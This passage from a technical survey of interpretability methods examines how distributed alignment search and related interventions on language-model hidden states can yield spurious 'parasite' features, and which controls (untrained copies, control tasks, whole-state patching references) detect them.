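They also consider whether the block contains two real position signals that cancel out. In the toy network, swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 2 and swapping along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 2, so swapping both has no effect. No experiment on the whole block could rule this out. They find this explanation implausible because such pairs of directions should exist in almost every feed-forward block between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it, and it would be surprising if all these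 blocks took part in the task.

Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should depend this much on the boundaries between components. The random-weight result is useful whether or not we call the direction an illusion, because a search that also succeeds on a random block can't show that the trained block represents the position.

### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the hidden vector between layers, where a swap can't exploit a route around the component. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't enough, using examples that all come from that hidden vector and don't need a null space.

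A *parasite feature* joins two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. The *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property. Moving the hidden vector along the *steering direction* changes the output predictably. A network can have both without using one to control the other.

Sutter and colleagues' main example tests the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a subject's gender controls the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are". An English model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", but it needs the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". No competent model chooses the verb by gender, but a swap can make it appear to.

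#### How the two directions combine

Suppose a hidden vector has two entries. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The second controls the verb, which is plural when this entry is above 0.5 and singular when it is below −0.5. All the subjects are singular, so the second entry is always −1.

DAS uses the same direction to read the difference between source and base and to write the change. A general invertible linear map can separate the two steps:

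$$h^{*}=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the direction it reads, $w$ is the direction it writes, and $r\cdot w=1$. Let $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1.5)$. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the difference along $r$ is 2, so the base moves from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,2)$ and the verb becomes plural. If both subjects have the same gender, nothing moves.

In real data, the values vary within each gender. Suppose they lie within 0.1 of −1 or +1. Two subjects of different genders are then at least 1.8 apart, and two of the same gender are at most 0.2 apart. If $w=(1,\lambda)$, then $\lambda$ must be large enough for a gap of 1.8 to move the second entry from −1 past 0.5, and small enough that a gap of 0.2 can't move it out of the singular region. Any $\lambda$ between 0.83 and 2.5 works. The theorem in *Parasite Features* generalises this calculation. If $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$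 are the discriminative and steering directions, a suitable map exists whenever they aren't parallel and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}>\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}.$$

$\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is how far each class is from the midpoint along $\psi_D$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class. Along $\psi_S$, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the threshold for changing the output, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from a hidden vector to a threshold, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest value of any hidden vector. In the example, the left side is $0.5/0.2=2.5$ and the right side is $1.5/1.8=0.83$.

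The proof has a gap when the base and source belong to the same class, because it shows only that the swap leaves the output unchanged. That output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gave the algorithm's answer before the swap. The gender rule fails this condition, since an English model doesn't output "the woman are". Checking the network's ordinary outputs would therefore rule out the gender rule, but it would not rule out a false account of addition, which can still predict the right sums.

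A rotation can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. As in the toy network, it can transfer at most half of the difference, so here it would move the second entry only from −1 to about 0. A rotation would be enough if the network encoded gender twice as strongly, with values near −2 and +2.

#### When two directions are independent

The definition requires the directions to be causally independent in the network, which Sutter and colleagues admit is hard to define precisely. They propose two conditions and think either should normally be enough. *Data-level independence* means the two properties are unrelated in the training data, so we wouldn't expect a competent model to connect them. The gender example meets this condition because English verbs don't agree with their subject's gender. *Subspace-level independence* means moving along the discriminative direction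 doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

Directions that fail both conditions might still be independent. It is unclear whether they are when the two properties are related, as a carry and a tens digit are.

#### The agreement experiment

Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden vector, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap changes only the first coordinate of the result. For comparison, they trained ordinary DAS with one direction.

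The Pythia-1B experiment used 400 pairs for training and 50 held-out pairs for testing. The more flexible map gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers, and more consistently than DAS. A repeat of the experiment on two other models measured how much the swap raised the odds of the intended verb form over the other. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map raised the odds about 17-fold at its best layer and DAS about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised them about 12-fold.

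So ordinary DAS can also produce a strong effect for a rule the model doesn't follow. The more flexible map includes every rotation as a special case, so its slightly lower score in GPT-2 Medium must come from training, not a lack of expressiveness.

#### The carry digit again

The second experiment tests a hypothesis that researchers do take seriously. DAS had little success finding the carry digit in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues trained the more flexible map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 held-out ones. They found a feature that seemed to control the carry digit, so that changing the carry moved the answer by 10.

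They then trained maps to make a change in the carry move the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 3, yet at layer 20 the maps reached an interchange accuracy of at least 96.6% for every one of these values. High accuracy for 10 is therefore not evidence that Llama uses a carry digit in this form, because the same procedure does just as well for rules that are certainly false.

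That leaves open whether the feature for 10 is itself a parasite, since a flexible map might find a real feature when there is one. Two further checks suggest that it is a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved hidden vectors to points all over the learned plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay on opposite sides of the plane but within the same region of constant output, so moving from one group to the other did not change the answer. To change the answer by 10, they had to move at right angles to the line between the two groups. The linear part of the map can distort angles, so the right angle is weak evidence, and the unchanged answer matters more. For a real feature, the number of the subject in ordinary subject–verb agreement, each group already lay in the region that produces its own verb form.

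Sutter and colleagues also removed the learned plane from the hidden vector and ran the rest of the model. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is larger than for a typical random plane but is only about three sums in a thousand. They treat this as strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the plane, but not as proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

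#### Why they pass, and how they differ from the earlier case

A parasite feature generalises because both of its parts do. The model distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, including subjects absent from the training pairs, and moving along the steering direction changes the verb in a wide range of sentences. The fitted map only has to connect the gender distinction to the steering direction.

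A gerrymandered feature can even generalise to new vocabulary. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentence's topic control the answer, with entertainment meaning "positive" and food meaning "negative". On test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other one.

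These features differ from the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 in ways that affect how a researcher could detect them:

| | Direction in the feed-forward block | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|
| Part that separates the inputs | Has no connection to the output | May do a real job elsewhere, such as choosing "he" or "she" |
| Part that changes the output | Almost inactive on ordinary inputs | May be active on ordinary inputs |
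| Angle between the parts | Perpendicular | Any angle, as long as they aren't parallel |
| What the parts encode | The same variable | Often two unrelated variables |

Sutter and colleagues describe the case found by Makelov and colleagues as a special case of their own. Removing the null-space part would probably not expose a parasite feature, because later layers may read both of its directions. Their argument for calling the feature unfaithful depends on judging the two directions to be causally independent, which is easy to accept for gender and verbs but harder to establish for a carry. Because the argument doesn't depend on null spaces, it avoids the objection of Wu, Geiger and colleagues.

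### Swaps that create unusual states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) studies how swaps make hidden vectors diverge from those that real inputs produce. The paper calls a divergence *harmless* if it stays within directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, and *pernicious* if it activates pathways that are normally hidden.

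The toy network has examples of both harmless and pernicious divergence. Without interventions, its hidden vector always has the form $(x,0,x)$. Swapping the third unit gives $(1,0,3)$, which doesn't have this form but differs from the natural vector $(3,0,3)$ only in the disconnected unit, so the divergence is harmless. Swapping along the suspicious direction gives $(2,1,1)$, which activates the dormant unit, so the divergence is pernicious.

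Their remedy adds a term to the training loss to keep the vector after the swap close to those the network naturally produces for the intended variable values. In the toy network, the natural vector for the intended value is $(3,0,3)$. Swapping along $(1,0,1)$ reaches it exactly, so the extra term would favour the direction in which the network really stores $x$. But distance alone doesn't separate harmless from pernicious divergence very well, because the harmless vector is 2.0 away from $(3,0,3)$ and the pernicious one is 2.4.

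The remedy should work against the gender rule. When the source is feminine, the natural vectors to imitate come from sentences about women, which lead to "is", so the extra term opposes the main loss, which rewards "are". The carry digit is harder. If we remove the carry from 27 + 64, the natural vectors to imitate come from sums such as 21 + 60, which lead to 81, so both terms favor the same answer. Sutter and colleagues also point out that the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, so a parasite feature can move the hidden vector to a value that the network naturally produces on other inputs.

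### Which of these cases are overfitting

More data reduces statistical overfitting, but it doesn't fix a failure of identification, where two or more explanations predict the same result for every swap in the test. More swaps of the same kind can't distinguish those explanations.

As we saw for DAS, a direction can make an irrelevant difference affect the model's output. The result is overfitting if that difference follows the causal variable only in the training pairs, and a gerrymandered feature that can pass held-out tests if it also follows the variable on new inputs.

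| Case | Result on new inputs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 direction fitted to sentences with only two names | Clearly worse than in training | Overfitting |
| Lookup table that matches any network to any algorithm | No rule for inputs outside the table | Overfitting |
| GPT-2 direction in the feed-forward block, fitted to many names | Still works with new names and a new template | Identification |
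| Topic controls sentiment in Llama | Still works with new nouns and adjectives | Identification |
| Carry changes the answer by 1 to 9 in Llama | At least 96.6% on held-out sums | Identification |

The first row comes from a separate check in which Makelov and colleagues deliberately trained DAS on too few names. Both problems can therefore occur with the same model, task and method. Training on more names improves the test score but does not reduce the null-space problem.

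More varied data can still weaken some parasite features. The theorem's condition must hold for every hidden vector, so unusual inputs make it harder to satisfy. In the gender example, suppose a wider range of subjects had values between 0.4 and 1.6 on the feminine side, and the reverse on the masculine side. The left side of the condition would fall to 0.42 and the right side would rise to 1.88, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a perfect match. But most subjects would still be far enough from the boundary for the swap to work. A researcher who saw accuracy fall from 100% to 90% would be unlikely to conclude that the feature was false.

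Generalisation therefore rules out less than one might expect from the triviality arguments. It excludes mappings that someone has to extend by hand for each new case, like Putnam's, but not a fixed combination of directions that each work reliably. To reject such a combination, we need other evidence, such as the same method also succeeding on a rule known to be false or on a model with random weights.

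Sutter and colleagues note that finding a parasite feature doesn't show that the hypothesized variable is absent. Llama may still compute a carry digit and store it in a nonlinear form that neither DAS nor the more flexible map can isolate.

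## Controls that separate the network's feature from the method's

A gerrymandered feature can keep working on new inputs. To expose one that does, a researcher has to change the network's weights, the labels, the size of the featurizer, or how much of the hidden vector the swap copies, and then check how the score changes.

### Refitting on an untrained copy

This control tests whether the method needs a network that has learned the causal variable. To run it:

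1. Make several copies of the network with the same architecture and new random weights.
2. Fit the featurizer or mask to each copy, using the same pairs and the same search over settings. If the score on the trained network is the best of 32 layers, the score on each copy should be too.
3. Score every fit on the pairs that the trained network answers correctly. Filtering by the copies' own answers would leave hardly any pairs, and most of those would be lucky guesses.
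4. Run whole-state patching on the copies as well. It transfers whatever arbitrary answer the copy gives to the source, so its IIA should be close to chance.

If the held-out score on the copies is close to the score on the trained network, that counts against the feature. Deep reversible featurizers failed this test on untrained Pythia models. Less expressive methods can also find effects in an untrained network. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested checkpoints from Pythia-1B's training on two of the 29 grammar tasks in their benchmark, *CausalGym*. DAS with a single direction found an effect at every checkpoint, including the first, before any training.

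A high score on the copies means that the featurizer would have scored well whether or not the trained network had the variable. The original score is therefore not evidence for the variable, though the network may still have it.

A low score on untrained copies is evidence that the featurizer isn't doing the task itself, but weaker evidence that it hasn't found a parasite feature. For example, the false rule that gender controls the verb combines two directions that training probably makes much easier to find, so the rule could fit the trained network and fail on an untrained copy. A fit can also fail on a copy because gradient descent stopped too early, so the training loss should be reported with the score.

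Resetting only part of the network, as Cao, Sanh and Rush did for masks, can give a more specific answer. If the fit still works when the layers before the swap are reset, the featurizer is probably computing the variable from the raw tokens. If the fit still works when the layers after the swap are reset instead, the featurizer can steer layers that never learned to use the variable.

### Refitting with arbitrary labels

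Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced *control tasks* for probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from hidden vectors. In a control task, each word gets a random label, so the probe can only do well by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 10 points.

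Arora and colleagues adapted this idea to swaps, measuring the effect of each swap by a *log odds ratio*. If "is" is eight times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is four times as likely as "is" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 32. The score is the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5. A swap with no effect scores 0.

One paper created a control task by replacing the two answers with unrelated words. For example, in a task where the subject's gender determines whether "he" or "she" comes next, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The paper then refitted each method and subtracted its effect on the control task from its effect on the real task.

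They compared several ways of choosing a single direction, with 400 training and 100 test examples per task. DAS learns the direction from the output after the swap. A linear probe takes it from the weights of a classifier, and the difference of means takes it from the average hidden vectors of the two classes. These are the scores at the best part of the sentence, averaged over layers and tasks:

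| Pythia model | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity | Difference of means: effect | Difference of means: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

DAS has by far the largest effects, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it can produce an effect about three quarters as large for the arbitrary words. The probe is more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more. The probe's selectivity is slightly higher than its effect, which means some of its swaps moved the arbitrary words in the wrong direction.

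The figures for the probe and the difference of means are probably too low. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected the order, the probe and the difference of means came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS stayed above it.

A feature can be real even when selectivity is low. For example, the model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", even though DAS can also join the same gender direction to one that favours "give" over "dog". The false carries that add a number from 1 to 9 to a sum are the same kind of control task.

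Selectivity, the difference between DAS's effects on the real and control tasks, depends partly on how easy it is to make the model output "dog" or "give", because cross-entropy trains DAS to make the answer as likely as possible on both tasks. Selectivity therefore doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from the network.

#### A version that tests memorisation

The control task in *CausalGym* uses arbitrary labels, but they still follow the two real classes, so a direction that separates the classes can pass a held-out test without memorising anything. To measure memorisation, a researcher has to assign labels that don't follow the classes, as Hewitt and Liang did.

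For the colour task, this would mean giving each of the 110 training questions a random letter, training DAS to produce the source question's letter, and scoring it on new pairs made from the same questions. Chance is 25%. If DAS reached 60%, it could evidently store a letter for many individual questions at that layer, and a similar training score on the real task would be weak evidence of a feature. Scores on new questions are uninformative here, because no method can predict a random letter for a question that was not in its training set.

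### Accuracy against complexity

A control task measures how well a method can perform with meaningless labels. Another approach measures how complex a featurizer must be to reach its score.

Voita and Titov (2020) use *description length*, the number of bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden vectors. One way to calculate it is to divide the examples into blocks and predict each block after training on the earlier ones:

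$$L=-\sum_{j}\sum_{i\in\text{block }j}\log_2 p_{j-1}(y_i),$$

where $p_{j-1}(y_i)$ is the probability of the right label after training on the first $j-1$ blocks. A label with a probability of 1 costs nothing, and a guess among four equally likely labels costs 2 bits.

The same calculation works for swaps if $y_i$ is the output that the algorithm predicts. For 300 pairs from the colour task, encoding these outputs by guessing takes 600 bits. Suppose one featurizer is at chance on the first 50 pairs and then gives the predicted letter a probability of 0.87, which takes 0.2 bits a pair. Its total is 150 bits. Another is at chance for the first 200 pairs before it becomes equally accurate, so its total is 420 bits. Both have the same final accuracy, but the second had to learn much more from the examples. Later blocks must use new questions, or a featurizer can shorten the code by memorising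 the old ones.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) instead report accuracy and complexity together. Suppose a rotation is 70% accurate, a four-layer reversible network 95%, and an eight-layer one 94%. The eight-layer network is more complex and less accurate than the four-layer one, so we can ignore it. The remaining featurizers form a *Pareto curve*, on which higher accuracy always requires more complexity.

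Code length and featurizer complexity are most useful when compared with the same measure on an untrained copy of the network, as with the accuracy curves for reversible networks. A shorter code or a simpler featurizer on the trained network suggests that training made the variable easier to find. But a short code doesn't rule out a parasite feature, because connecting two directions takes very little complexity.

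Researchers never agreed on one measure for probes, partly because they wanted to know different things. There is no reason to restrict the probe if the question is only whether the hidden vector contains some information. Networks keep nearly all the information in their input, so a strong enough probe will find almost anything the input determines. How easily the network could use that information depends on what counts as easy for that network.

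Sutter and colleagues say in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that there is no principled way to choose because there is no accepted theory of how networks encode information. Their list of options also includes unsupervised probes, which are not fitted to labels.

The measures can also rank the same methods differently. HyperDAS looks fairly simple because it swaps along 128 directions, but a whole network chooses those directions for each pair. A single DAS direction has far fewer parameters than a set of 16, yet under the linear approximation it can fit arbitrary signs on just as many pairs. It therefore makes sense to report the measure that matches the suspected problem, such as the ability to fit random labels when the concern is memorisation, and how the other measures would change the ranking.

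### Comparing a part with the whole

Whole-state patching measures how much of an effect the trained network produces at one particular layer and token, because it copies everything the source run computed there and involves no fitting. Control tasks and untrained copies can't measure this, since they test a method on a whole task or a whole network.

Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as the reference for every learned effect. They measure how far a swap moves the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. $T$ is the *total effect* of replacing the whole input, and $G$ is the effect of copying the whole state at the site under study. Just before the output, all the information passes through one hidden vector, so $G$ equals $T$. The two are also equal if the swap copies every token's state at one layer, but they generally differ if it copies only a single token's state at an earlier layer.

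#### Why a part can exceed the whole

Under the linear approximation we used for rotations, swapping along a direction $u$ of length 1 has an effect of $(w\cdot u)(u\cdot\Delta)$. If $u_1,\dots,u_d$ are perpendicular directions that together span the hidden space, their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(w\cdot u_i)(u_i\cdot\Delta)=w\cdot\Delta.$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative effect in total.

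Take two dimensions, with $\Delta=(5,0)$ and $w=(1,2)$. The source and base differ only in the first coordinate, but the output responds to both. Copying the whole difference changes the output by 5. Now split the swap into two perpendicular parts:

| Direction copied | Distance moved along it | Resulting move | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1=(0.8,0.6)$ | 4 | (3.2, 2.4) | $3.2+2\times2.4=8$ |
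| $u_2=(-0.6,0.8)$ | −3 | (1.8, −2.4) | $1.8-2\times2.4=-3$ |
| Both | | (5, 0) | 5 |

The first part has 1.6 times the effect of the whole because it raises the second coordinate by 2.4, although that coordinate is the same in both inputs. The second part moves it back. The direction $(1,0)$ contains exactly what changed between the inputs, and its effect is 5, so the larger effect of $u_1$ doesn't mean that $u_1$ isolates the variable better.

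This is like the tilt towards a quirk in the training data, except that the added coordinate affects the output but doesn't differ between the inputs.

If all pairs share the same gradient up to scale, the largest effect that any single direction can have, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the average difference. The angle in the example is 63 degrees, so the maximum is 1.62 times the whole. Just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, which gives 3.3 times the whole. They could calculate this limit before training anything, and it was typically within 2–6% of the largest effect that a search found.

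#### What the objective selects

The network limits how large an effect a direction can have, and the training objective determines where in that range the learned direction's effect falls. Cross-entropy on the source's answer is an *effect-seeking* objective because a larger effect keeps lowering the loss, even after the swap has matched the source run. A *target-aimed* objective is lowest at a chosen effect size and rises on either side. Probes and differences of means use neither kind of objective, because they don't use the output after a swap.

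Tanyel and Ayvaz compared objectives on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept 1,168 task-model combinations that had enough test pairs and a clear total effect. They started DAS from the same random directions with each objective and made the swaps just before the output, where the right reference is exactly $T$.

| DAS objective | What gives the lowest loss | Typical effect in each model |
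|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Certainty of the source's answer | 1.64–3.00 times $T$ |
| CDAS | The source run's output distribution | 0.91–1.06 times $T$ |
| Squared error | An effect of $T$ on every pair | A median of 3% from $T$ over all cases |

With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess. Using more directions didn't remove it. The excess was larger in the bigger models of each family.

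Testing on new examples didn't reliably remove the excess effect either. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. A held-out test removes the part of an effect that depends on particular entities, but the intervention can still push every pair's output past the source run's in the same way. The excess often disappeared when the test pairs had a different construction or template.

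IIA can hide the fact that a direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching. If whole-state patching already gets every pair right, a direction with three times the effect has the same IIA. This was true in 317 of the cases where the direction had the larger effect, so comparisons with whole-state patching need log odds as well as accuracy.

### Effects inside the network

Earlier in the network, $G$ has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six small models, for individual parts of a sentence at every second layer. With cross-entropy, DAS had a clearly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the input change could reach.

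In one example from the film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the review says "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source run has a negative review. Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produces 9% of the total effect, whereas copying one learned direction there produces 86%.

Most of this excess comes from a change in attention, the weights that determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens. Copying the whole state changes the attention to "cherished" only through differences that an attention head responds to. A learned direction can use differences that no head responds to and move the state along a direction that increases attention, so that the last token takes more from "cherished" than it does in the base run.

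To test this, the researchers fixed all later attention weights at their values in the base run. The learned effect at "cherished" fell from 86% to 9% of the total effect. Across all sites, fixing the weights removed 58% of the excess over whole-state patching but kept 90% of the effect of whole-state patching.

The choice of target also matters. A squared error loss with $T$ as its target still produced effects above $G$ at most sites, because one site usually carries only part of the total effect. With the site's own $G$ as the target, the same loss produced effects close to $G$.

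Two directions that needed no such training help separate the effect of the geometry from that of the optimiser. Across all sites except those of the two-friends task, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. Whether patching one direction has more effect than patching the whole state therefore depends on the direction chosen, and training for a large effect is just an efficient way to find one that does.

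### Rereading published scores

The CausalGym results included whole-state patching, but Arora and colleagues didn't use it to judge the size of the DAS effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the DAS effect by the whole-state patching effect and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. On the ten tasks where the mix-up of token positions didn't matter, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size. The other methods exceeded whole-state patching in only 76 of 600 comparisons.

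Finding a better part of the sentence can't explain DAS's advantage over whole-state patching. The advantage remained almost unchanged when the benchmark's maps were rebuilt in six models and whole-state patching was measured at the sites where DAS did best.

The selectivity results support a similar conclusion. DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task, except in the two smallest of the nine model sizes.

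Part of the original study holds up in the comparison. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1B carries the word "no" through a sentence until the model can use it to predict "any" instead of "some". The same path appears in the rebuilt map at the sites where whole-state patching has its largest effects.

Some published recovered effects above 100% may be noise. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that one DAS direction for sentiment recovered 109.8% of the total effect in Pythia-1.4B, at a site where whole-state patching gives exactly 100%. Repeating the fit from three random starts gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

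### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in this way:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site. Inside the network, also measure how much the site adds when the swap copies one other part of the sentence at that layer. Use whichever gives the larger effect on the training pairs, and measure it on the test pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as additional evidence about the site.
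3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend fixing the attention weights in each case to find out how much of the effect depends on changing them. For each test pair at each site, the whole check takes at most five runs with a swap and needs no gradients.

The first step allows for a second part of the sentence because two words may carry the same information. In the film review, "sweet" and "cherished" both express the sentiment, so the output still depends on one when the swap changes only the other. These are the results for DAS with cross-entropy, as multiples of the total effect:

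| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Share of learned effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | None | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction has about the same effect as the network's own computation. At "cherished", most of the direction's effect is in excess of the network's, and at "I", there is no sign that the network passes anything on. The reference includes the contribution of a second part of the sentence, so a ratio below 1, as at "sweet" in layer 2, does not count against the direction.

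The check needs pairs whose predicted output is the source's own answer, so it can't use the salmon pair. For the position variable, a researcher could run the check on sources that put the answer in a different position but keep the letters A to D.

### Matching the source run with CDAS

Bao and colleagues (2026) also blame the objective. They argue that maximising the probability of a target makes steering prone to overfitting, and they propose a variant of DAS called CDAS. It keeps the same swap but compares the output distribution after the swap, $p$, with that of the source run, $q$. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

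$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)}$ measures how far $p$ is from $m$. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 0.70 and "great" a probability of 0.30. If the swap raises "terrible" from 0.70 to 0.95, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.36 to 0.05, but the CDAS loss rises from 0 to 0.06. Training on the CDAS loss therefore discourages pushing the probability past 0.70.

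In tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS removed almost all of the excess just before the output but helped much less inside the network. Whole-state patching had no clearly positive effect at 4,630 sites. Training with cross-entropy produced a larger effect than whole-state patching at 4,300 of these sites, and training with CDAS did so at 3,720. CDAS still uses the output of the entire source run as its target, which a site with no information about the variable should not be able to produce.

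These tests measured the size of effects, so they are evidence about whether the effects are too large, not about memorisation. A direction can rely on quirks of the training pairs whether it is trained to produce a moderate output or an extreme one. Testing whether CDAS memorises less would require training both versions on the same small sets of pairs and comparing the gaps between their training and held-out scores.

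CDAS also applies more narrowly than ordinary DAS. Matching the source run makes sense for the film review, but on the salmon pair it would reward F instead of C.

### Whether an excess can be informative

A defender of learned directions can reply that the output does change, so if one direction has three times the effect of the whole state, the network must have a pathway that allows this. In the dispute over null spaces, Wu, Geiger and colleagues suggested that well-supported cases of this kind could reveal latent causal structure. The extra effect is also useful to anyone who wants to steer a model or find out how far someone else could steer it.

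Another defence is that whole-state patching may be too low a reference. If the state contains two variables that push the output in opposite directions, copying the whole state will weaken the effect of the first. Patching only a direction that isolates the first variable should then have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the second defence on six subject-verb agreement tasks. In the original pairs, the noun changes along with its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". They built new pairs in which only the number changes, which should remove any opposing effect of the noun. DAS exceeded the total effect by about as much on the new pairs as on the originals, with per-model medians of 1.20–2.14 and 1.17–2.09 times $T$ respectively. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. An opposing effect of the noun is therefore an unlikely explanation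 on these tasks, though the pairs can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

They answer the first defence by separating two claims. Moving the output along a direction shows what the network can be made to do, while whole-state patching shows what it does with the difference between these two inputs. If the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that supports the first claim but doesn't strengthen the second. It also doesn't show that the direction is wrong. In GPT-2, the direction in the hidden vector that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful also had a larger effect than the whole vector.

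It is also a mistake to trust a direction just because it has no excess. In the toy network with a dormant unit, the suspect direction has a ratio of exactly 1 to the full hidden vector, but comparing it with a copy of just the first two units would reveal the problem. The references should therefore include both the full hidden vector and the smallest natural component that contains the direction.

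For the same reason, the comparison detects only some parasite features. In a competent model, copying the whole state from "woman" into "man" should leave the verb singular, so a direction that makes it plural would fail the third step. A false carry feature can pass if it leads to the same answer as copying the whole state, because the two effects may then be similar.

### Which control to use for which failure

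The held-out and cross-distribution tests are in the table because none of the other controls replaces them.

| Control | Memorised examples | Narrow fit | Gerrymandered feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Main test | Misses it | Misses it |
| Cross-distribution test | Also detects it | Main test | Catches only those that fail on the new inputs |
| Untrained copy | Shows whether the method can fit the training pairs without a learned feature | Misses it unless combined with new kinds of input | Catches a featurizer that does the task itself, but may miss parasite features |
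| Random label for each prompt | Measures how much the method can memorise | Misses it | Misses it |
| Arbitrary answers for the real classes, or a rule known to be false | Misses it | Misses it | Shows that the method can connect a real distinction to an unrelated output |
| Description length or Pareto curve | A long code is a warning sign | Misses it | Can flag complex featurizers, but misses simple combinations of directions |
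| Whole-state patching at the same site | Can flag effects on training pairs that the whole state doesn't produce | Misses it | Catches effects that the whole state doesn't produce, but misses those that it does |
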